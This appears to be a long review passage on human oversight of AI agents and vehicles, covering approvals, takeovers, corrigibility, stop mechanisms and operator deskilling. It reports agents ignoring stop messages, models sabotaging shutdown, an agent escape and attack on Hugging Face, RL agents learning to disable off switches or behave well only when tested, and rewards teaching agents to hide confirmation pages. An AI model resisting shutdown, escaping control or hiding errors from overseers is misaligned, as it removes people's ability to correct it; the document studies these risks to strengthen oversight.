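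Anthropic was promoting that automatic check, and the testers were working in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant approvals, but points out that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. The test did not include plans, so it provides no evidence on whether people would catch more of the dangerous steps in a plan.

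People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40%).

A prompt may not give even a careful reader enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

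Attackers could take advantage of both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Fewer, more informative requests would help with both. Users can approve one plan instead of many commands, but they then need another way to catch a bad command under a good plan.

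### When experienced users interrupt

With experience, some users stop approving individual actions and instead interrupt the agent when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this change in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

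Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who no longer see approval prompts can't use them to reject actions, so some interruptions may replace rejections. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. The data don't show how many errors users missed, so they aren't enough to judge how well users oversee the agent.

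Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions of its work as a coding agent. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the result. Users in this setting therefore interrupted much more often to tell the agent something than to do its next step, although a coding agent gives them less reason to take the mouse than a browser agent would.

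### The case for a person in control

Someone who performs the actions herself has to look at every page she uses, so she may notice a tick box, an extra fee or an odd date format that no plan mentions. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. One learned of it from a question the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. A person buying the tickets herself would have had to deal with the residency box.

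Users seem to recognise this advantage. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people sometimes take over before anything has gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo. They do this especially in tasks they have already had to repeat because of errors.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared doing a task with overseeing an agent that does it. They built 16 websites, each containing a dark pattern (a design that manipulates users, such as a ticked box that shares their data). Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

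People noticed manipulation slightly more often when they did the work themselves. They reported none in 59% of cases, compared with 66% when overseeing an agent. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which overseers followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One overseer said of the products on offer, "I did not even see other ones."

Yet overseers avoided more of the tricks. They did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 websites, equally well on four and worse on two. Four of the results differ widely:

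| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Much of the improvement may be due to Operator itself, which the researchers chose because it had avoided the most tricks without supervision. Overseers also often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided a trick they had not identified. The registration result is a reason not to rely on the agent to ask questions. In earlier tests, Operator had asked for confirmation before creating an account, but most overseers of this task still let the unnecessary registration go ahead.

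The study's results undermine the idea that a person in control will reliably catch what an overseer misses. It did not test takeover directly, because nobody could take control from the agent partway through, but participants working alone had every detail in front of them and still left two-thirds of the ticked boxes unchanged, largely out of habit. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus that the Waymo did, though some may have seen the signals and ignored them.

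Typing also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is checking the work. In the programming experiment, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. A person who takes over to finish a booking quickly may not stop to review the details or consider what could go wrong.

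Timing also limits how much taking control helps people spot errors. The traveller who takes the mouse will look closely at the page from then on, but she first has to notice the wrong date while the agent is still in control. Her closer attention helps most with later errors, such as a return date in the wrong month, but only if she stays in control long enough to reach them.

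## Who has the last word when person and agent disagree

A user can notice the wrong date, find the cause and write a clear correction, and the agent can still book the wrong flight. Suppose she writes, "This site puts the month first, so pick both dates from the calendar." The agent could fail to follow this in three ways:

- It misunderstands her. It opens the calendar but picks 7 June, because it thinks she meant that her own request had the day and month the wrong way round.
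- It forgets. It picks 6 July for the outbound flight, but by the time it reaches the return flight it no longer has the instruction and types 10/07.
- It acts against the instruction. It still has her message but types the date anyway, because the calendar is slow to load.

An agent can make a wrong booking because it misunderstood an instruction, forgot it, or read it and carried on regardless. A clearer message helps with misunderstanding, and software that shows the agent the instruction again at every step helps with forgetting. Neither does much when the agent disregards an instruction it has read.

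### Misunderstanding a correction

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well web agents take in a message that arrives partway through a task. In one version, the user's original request contained a mistake and the message corrected it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 89 of 165 tasks with the correction and only 4 without it. It clearly used the corrections but still failed nearly half the tasks. Some of those tasks were probably too hard for it even with the right request from the start, a condition the comparison didn't include.

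An agent can acknowledge a correction without carrying it out. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. The form is therefore a better place than the agent's reply to check whether a correction has worked.

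### The OpenClaw inbox

An agent can also lose an instruction it had followed correctly. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task gets too big, many agents replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out the user's instruction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message from their phones. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk.

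In screenshots that Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

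The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why her messages failed to stop it. The software may have held them back until the model finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and continued. In its apology the agent wrote "I violated it", but that doesn't settle whether it knowingly disobeyed, because a model can produce a plausible confession just from reading the user's complaint. To tell forgetting from disobedience, a developer needs a log of the text the model received before each action.

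*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) lists keeping to constraints over long tasks among the field's open problems. A rule as simple as Yue's doesn't have to depend on the model's memory. Her email account could let the agent read emails but not delete them until she approves, and compaction couldn't remove that restriction.

### Stop messages that agents read and ignored

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how agents respond to a stop message during a task. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory and load, and write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. A later test with a Google model again placed the notice at the end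 of a command's output.

| Models | Where the halt appeared | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, later test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. When the request to stop was in the conversation, they tended to finish the task before mentioning it.

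Ignoring a halt in command output is defensible, because an attacker can put text there too, and an agent that obeys whatever it reads in a file or on a web page is easy to hijack. The results for halts in the conversation are more worrying, because that is where a user would type "stop". Still, the remaining commands were few and harmless, and both OpenAI models are old. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, which included the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 runs, and the other five models each stopped in at most 5 of 20. Those halts also arrived in tool output, so the results don't show how newer models treat a stop from the user.

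Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models during a task that their environment was about to shut down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish the task. One did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

### What a takeover avoids

Misunderstanding and forgetting matter much less during a takeover, because the person picks 6 July herself and the agent has no instruction to interpret or remember. Both problems can return when she hands back control, since the agent may misread what she did or lose the record of it during compaction.

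A takeover prevents the agent from acting against the user only if the software disconnects it from the mouse and keyboard. If the user just asks the agent to pause while she uses the browser, the takeover depends on the agent obeying, as with any other instruction. Yue regained control by ending the process, which didn't require the agent to agree.

### The vehicle's veto

Driverless car companies deliberately give the car a veto, meaning the power to refuse or delay a correction. All seven that replied to Senator Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A veto makes good sense for a suggested path because the planner can check whether the path runs into anything the sensors detect, whether it leaves the drivable area, and whether the car can physically follow it. If the car refuses wrongly, it usually just stays where it is.

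An answer to a question is much harder to check. The car asked because it couldn't settle the matter itself, so it has little independent evidence against a wrong reply. Suppose that before asking about a school bus, the car puts the probability that the bus's signals are on at p, and that the person gives a wrong answer with probability e. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is:

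P(on | "No") = p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If the car was completely undecided (p = 0.5) and people are wrong once in 100 times, the chance that the signals were on after a person says they were off is 1%. A car that trusts the answer would probably drive on. If the car was already 99% sure that the signals were on, the chance is 50%, and it should stay put and ask again. The veto therefore protects best when the car was almost sure before it asked, which is probably why the assurances to Markey helped so little with the school bus in Austin.

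The car can still limit the damage by treating "No" as permission to creep forward while it keeps looking for flashing lights and children. Collision avoidance should also stay on in an area that a person has marked as free of obstacles.

### The demand that an agent accept correction

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often want an agent to accept correction even when it disagrees, a property they call corrigibility. They want this because the agent's goals or judgement may be what has gone wrong. An agent that can veto corrections uses that same judgement to decide, so it is most likely to refuse a correction when it is most needed.

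There is also an argument that a well-designed agent would accept correction for its own reasons. Suppose an agent thinks that a purchase is right with probability p, which is above one half, and that its user judges purchases correctly with probability q. A right purchase is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and no purchase 0. The agent can expect:

- 10(2p − 1) if it buys without asking
- 10(p + q − 1) if it lets her decide

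Letting her decide is better whenever q is greater than p. For example, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.8, the expected value is 4 if she decides and 2 if she doesn't. Her veto is useful to the agent because it gives it information about what she wants.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this argument breaks down if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident. It cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that infers what they really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. That is a good reason to let an agent question an instruction, but p is the agent's own estimate. A faulty agent that puts p at 0.99 will overrule a user who is right 95% of the time, and further calculation with the same estimate won't reveal the fault.

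The two arrangements conflict less than they first appear to, because a car that refuses a path stays still, whereas an agent that refuses to stop keeps going. A sensible rule is that either the person or the agent can halt the agent's work, but both must agree before it does anything risky. Under this rule, the agent may decline to make a purchase it thinks is a mistake, but it must stop when the person tells it to.

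The rule needs two exceptions. Stopping immediately can be dangerous, for instance when a vehicle is in the oncoming lane, so the agent needs some freedom over how it stops. Staying still can also be dangerous, as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and rejects every path out. Someone must then be able to drive it along a path it has rejected, which removes a safeguard.

### How a penalty can teach an agent to avoid correction

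Training can make an agent less likely to accept correction, even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, developers give an agent a numerical score, called a reward, and adjust its policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They might lower the reward each time a person intervenes, reasonably assuming that people intervene when the agent has made a mistake.

Suppose the travel agent gets 10 points for each completed booking and loses 5 for each intervention. Checking the dates takes extra time, which loses it 1 point, but reduces the share of bookings with wrong dates from 30% to 5%. The agent also chooses whether to show the user a confirmation page. She catches and fixes every wrong date if she sees the page, and catches one in ten if she doesn't.

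| What the agent does | Wrong dates | Interventions | Average reward, minus 5 per intervention | Average reward, minus 5 per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks dates, shows page | 5% | 5% | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Checks dates, skips page | 5% | 0.5% | 8.98 | 8.75 |
| Doesn't check, shows page | 30% | 30% | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| Doesn't check, skips page | 30% | 3% | 9.85 | 8.50 |

If training penalizes interventions, the agent scores best by not checking the dates and skipping the page. The user then gets a wrong date in 27% of bookings, while the developers see interventions drop to 3% and may think the agent has improved. This can happen without the agent planning it, because training reinforces the runs that scored well.

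A much larger penalty of 50 per intervention only partly solves the problem. It makes checking the dates worthwhile for the agent, but the agent still skips the page.

The last column includes a penalty for each wrong date, whether or not the user caught it. The agent now scores higher if it checks the dates, and it gains nothing by hiding the page. Developers don't need to inspect every booking. They could check one in ten at random and apply a penalty of 50 for each error they find, which gives the same averages. But they have to count the errors that the user fixed in time, because if they penalized only errors in finished bookings, the agent would score best by leaving the checking to her.

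### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Researchers have also looked for ways to train an agent so that interruptions don't affect what it learns. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as it would have without interruptions. They proved that some common learning algorithms have this property and others don't.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this result to other cases in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. The difference comes from how an algorithm estimates the value of moving to a new state, s′. Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, aim for these values:

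Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′ as carried out)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the new state. Q-learning assumes the agent will be able to take the best action in that state. This version of Sarsa uses the action actually taken, including one a supervisor imposed.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, but a supervisor stops it for good on half its attempts. The agent can disable the off switch by taking a detour that reduces the reward by 2. With γ set to 1, Q-learning values the direct route at 10 and the detour at 8, so it leaves the switch alone. Sarsa values the direct route at only 5, so it takes the detour. Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in a small simulated grid, where Q-learning left the off switch alone, while Sarsa and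 evolution strategies, a method that favours the policies that earn the most reward, learned to disable it.

In another test by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour before allowing it to do a real task, and blocked the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced one that tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt reasonably prefer the second agent, even though it receives less reward, because its behaviour reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

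An algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore harmful interference. The Q-learning agent learned to drink a bottle of whisky even though it made its later moves erratic. If the training data record the action the agent chose rather than the one carried out, Q-learning learns to avoid interference instead of ignoring it. So when a user overrides an agent's click with her own, the training data should record her click as the action taken.

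These results are a weak guarantee for today's agents. *The Veto Variable* points out that safe interruptibility holds only for particular algorithms and only in the limit of very long training. Developers usually train language-model agents by reinforcing whole runs that score well, which is probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning. Unlike the agents in the grid, these agents can also read a stop message and reason about it.

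*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries rewriting the goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. In one experiment, a language model had to write code that passed tests, and the rewritten goal kept it from trying to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. This is encouraging, but the researchers gave the model the new goal as an instruction, so the result depended on the model following instructions.

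### A stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

Munirathinam also built a stop into the software that runs the agent. It scanned the result of every tool the agent used and ended the run as soon as it found a halt notice, before the model could choose another action. It worked in all 120 runs across six models and stopped none of 60 other runs by mistake. When the models decided whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. As expected, the built-in stop was reliable because it didn't depend on the model's choice, and that is why a stop should work this way. However, it can't affect anything the agent has started outside that software.

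The agent must also be unable to change the stop mechanism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends running stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with system privileges that the agent lacks. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents to disable the back key or the functions that end a program. The person also needs to be able to reach the stop mechanism. Yue could message her agent from anywhere but could end its process only at the computer. A remote control that bypassed the chat would have let her stop the agent without running there.

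A stop also has to cover every copy of the agent and every account it can use. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop another agent that had got online (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Cancelling an agent's passwords and access keys limits what it can do while someone is still looking for the agent's running processes.

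AI systems often lack a way for people to stop them. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop could have existed but didn't, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one. The 80% is probably too high for AI use in general, because problems that someone stops early are less likely to be reported as incidents.

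When a person takes over, the software has to discard the agent's clicks and keystrokes until the person hands back control. The agent can have time to stop safely if it needs it, but the limit should be set by a timer that the agent cannot change. A self-driving car might get enough time to leave the oncoming lane, and a travel-booking agent enough to cancel a half-finished payment.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo a whole group at once, which would work for archived emails or an edited form. But undoing actions can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket, so the software should get the user's approval before buying one.

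## What happens to the operator's skills

A person who takes over from an agent may not have done the job herself for months. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to step in when something goes wrong, so she has to handle the hardest situations without the daily practice that would have prepared her for them.

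Bainbridge gives the example of an operator changing the output of a plant. A practised operator makes a few small adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, which makes the output swing around the target. A once-skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may overshoot too, and then she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her adjustment. People usually take over because something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than normal at that moment.

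### Which skills each correction exercises

An operator can lose three skills. The first is manual control, such as steering a car over delayed video. For computer-use agents, the equivalent is knowing how to use a particular program, such as where to find the refund form and what to enter in it. The second is planning and judgement, or working out what is wrong and what should happen next. The third is knowledge of how the agent behaves, including its usual mistakes and how it interprets instructions.

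| Skill | Goal-level correction | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | No practice | Practice |
| Planning and judgement | Practice if the person works out the new goal herself, but little if she approves a plan or picks an option | Practice |
| Knowledge of how the agent behaves | Practice, because she sees what the agent does with her correction | Little, except just after she hands back control |

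The table is an inference from what each kind of correction requires of a person. The available evidence concerns the first two skills and comes mostly from pilots, doctors and students who used other kinds of automation.

### Pilots who rely on automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

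The pilots' manual control was mostly intact. In one test they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this way, but the group strayed from just 1 of 48 assigned courses while approaching the airport area. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

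Navigation was much worse. When the researchers took away the computer that normally tracks the aircraft along its route and sets up each new leg, only one pilot completed the flight without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

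The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. When the researchers made the altimeter lag and disabled the automatic warning, all 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before the pilots came to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. It may also have missed small losses of manual control, because it counted only large errors. *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured smaller errors by recording how far 126 airline pilots deviated from the ideal path during a manual approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Manual control seems to fade without practice, though perhaps not enough to cause serious errors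 in most flights.

### Forgetting how to plan a flight

*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) tested people's skills before and after they used automation. Students with no experience of flight planning learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a manual flight computer. They came back every two weeks for five sessions, and 46 of the 59 finished. Everyone used the manual device in the first and last sessions. In between, one group kept using it, one alternated between it and an automated version on a tablet, and one used only the tablet.

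| Method in the three middle sessions | Correct answers, first session | Correct answers, last session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet only | 78% | 37% |

The tablet group's score fell significantly more than the score of the group that worked by hand. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020), Volz and Dorneich conclude that using the automation did not give people the practice they needed.

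The effect of automation is less certain than that conclusion suggests, because the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The group that always worked by hand also dropped to 53% by its second session, so ordinary forgetting by people who had only just learned the task probably explains much of the loss. Nobody told the students which answers were wrong, and repeating a calculation without feedback evidently did not restore their skill. With the tablet, students got about 97% right, so the lost skill would matter only when the tablet was unavailable or wrong.

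### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the AI was switched on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

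The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. If the AI caused the drop, using it part of the time for a few months noticeably weakened a skill they had practised for decades.

The drop may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

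A newer study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
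| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is possible. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results less reliable.

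The Norwegian study has the better design, because its three phases were planned in advance and each doctor took part in all of them. Together, the two studies make skill loss a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that using AI for a few months causes it.

### People who never learn the task

An experienced operator can at least relearn skills she has forgotten. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same skills.

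In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied this kind of problem in 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was biggest on questions about finding faults in code. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who mostly had it write the code.

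A person supervising an agent has to find faults. People took the quiz right after the task, so it measured what they had learned rather than what they later forgot. The result suggests that a new employee should do a task by hand before supervising an agent that does it.

### Learning to drive remotely

People who can already drive still have to learn to drive remotely. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses the training of 25 remote drivers in Las Vegas for Vay, a company that delivers rental cars by remote control. All had a licence and at least two years of ordinary driving experience. They drove 14,292 kilometres on city streets with a safety driver in the car, who had to correct their mistakes 183 times, about once every 78 kilometres.

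These interventions were most frequent in a trainee's first 200 kilometres. The rate fell steeply until about 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Typical mistakes were braking late for a sign and reacting late to other road users. In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 11 said braking was a challenge, partly because they could not feel the car slow down, though one very experienced driver said it had become "second nature".

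Hans works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that its training works. Weaker trainees may also have left early, which would make the average improve even if nobody learned anything. Still, the drivers' own accounts support the learning curve, and people very likely need time to get used to driving by video. The study doesn't show how quickly the skill fades, because nobody retested the drivers after a long break.

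### The risk in a takeover that people rarely use

If remote driving takes hundreds of kilometres to learn and the skill fades without practice, a company that has operators take over only as a last resort may be relying on drivers who are out of practice. This is an inference, since no published study has measured the skills of remote operators who rarely drive. Tesla's remote drivers have hit fixed objects at low speed, but Tesla has not disclosed how much they had practised recently.

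Short rescues give an operator very little driving practice. If each one covers 50 metres, she needs 4,000 of them to drive the 200 kilometres in which Vay's trainees needed the most help. Driving at 10 mph is easier than driving in ordinary city traffic, so she may not need that much experience. But the cars she rescues are often in awkward places, where she has to judge small distances.

The number of operators matters too. If they share takeovers equally, the average time between one operator's takeovers is:

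days between takeovers = number of operators / takeovers per day

If 100 operators share one takeover a day, each drives about once every 100 days. If better software cuts takeovers to one every ten days, each operator drives about once every 1,000 days. The cars are then safer overall, but each takeover may be riskier. Bainbridge writes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

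A company can shorten the gap between each operator's takeovers by giving them all to a small team. Five specialists would each take over once every five days at the original rate and once every 50 days after the improvement, though five people can barely cover every hour of the week. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it reserves its most complex remote tasks for a senior team in the United States. Even that team has only used the tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder in training, so its skill with the tool depends entirely on how good the training is.

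Frequent goal-level corrections don't solve this problem. An operator who suggests paths all day stays familiar with the cars and with judging traffic, but she gets no practice at braking over a delayed video link.

### When losing the skill does no harm

It doesn't matter if an operator loses her driving skills when she never has to drive and the vehicle can always stop safely without her. Bainbridge accepts this argument for machines that can be shut down simply and cheaply. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable rather than shut down, and if a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge thinks the response must be automatic, whatever it costs.

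The argument works well for most robotaxis. Motional's car, for example, comes to a controlled stop if it loses its connection, and a technician can come out to move it. Moving it takes ordinary driving skills, which the technician probably practised on the drive there. The remote staff still need good judgement to answer requests from the car, but they get regular practice as long as the company employs fewer people when requests decline.

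The argument often fails for computer-use agents because a transaction may have no safe stopping point partway through. Suppose an agent is paying 200 employees through a bank's website and stops after 120. The other 80 haven't been paid, and if someone restarts from the beginning, the company will pay the first 120 twice.

The payroll clerk now has to find out which payments went through, whether the next one is half entered, and how to finish before the bank's deadline. She knew where to look when she ran the payroll herself every month, but after a year of leaving it to the agent she may have forgotten, and the bank may have redesigned its website. She could tell the agent to make the remaining 80 payments, but she would still need to check that it had identified them correctly.

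Software designers can prevent some of these situations within one system by making a group of actions take effect together or not at all. This is much harder when a task involves an airline, a hotel and a bank, because the agent's developer can't make all three companies cancel their part of it. Somebody needs to remain able to do tasks like these by hand.

### Practice, simulation and recertification

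Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. *Flying the Needles* supports regular practice, since recent flying predicted precision well, but the pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work. Volz's alternating group worked by hand only once a month and finished with almost the same score as the group that practiced every two weeks. Both groups still lost about a third of their initial score, so practice should probably come with feedback on what went wrong.

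Simulators let operators practice without risk. Bainbridge thought people could learn how a process generally behaves on a very basic simulator, but could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. A remote driver would therefore need a simulator that reproduces the video delay and the car's braking. A payroll clerk might need only a copy of the bank's website with a half-finished job on it.

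Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular failures. Seven of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training, but they handled the failures in the test no better than the other pilots. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

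May Mobility has a promising way to find less predictable cases for training. When a remote assistant handles a request badly, the company turns the event into a simulation and reviews it with the assistant. Waymo also trains staff on recordings of real events. Neither company has published evidence that its staff make fewer mistakes as a result.

Waymo requires all remote assistants to complete recertification training every six months, and takes anyone who makes a mistake off live work until they have had more training. American pilots also lose the right to fly on instruments alone after six months without practice. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots' planning and diagnostic skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their manual control held up well.

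A six-month retraining interval therefore seems reasonable for requests that staff answer every day, but it may be too long for emergency tools that they use only in training. Waymo could check by testing staff just before they retrain and comparing their scores with the time since they last used each tool. If scores have already dropped three months after staff last used a tool, the company should shorten the interval.

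People who use computer-use agents at home or in a small business usually have no trainer or simulator. They can still do a task themselves occasionally, such as one payroll run in six, and write down the steps. If the agent then stopped after 120 payments, the clerk would have fairly recent experience and notes to work from. This uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes sense mainly for tasks that would be hard to leave unfinished.

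## How robots learn from takeovers and from subgoal corrections

When an agent obeys a correction without learning from it, a person may have to give the same correction again. Training the agent on the correction may stop it from repeating the mistake. Robotics researchers have tried training robots on both takeovers and corrected subgoals, and robots learn different things from each.

### Why copying an expert fails over long tasks

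The simplest way to train a robot is to record an expert doing the task and train a policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. This method, called behavioural cloning, works poorly over long tasks because the recordings cover only the states that the expert reaches. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car at the edge of the road. When the trained policy makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge, it has had little training on how to steer back, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

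Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how quickly such errors can add up. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. J is the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then behavioural cloning guarantees only that:

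J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from its first mistake. It has T chances to make that mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and the mistake can spoil up to T steps. Multiplying these gives T²ε.

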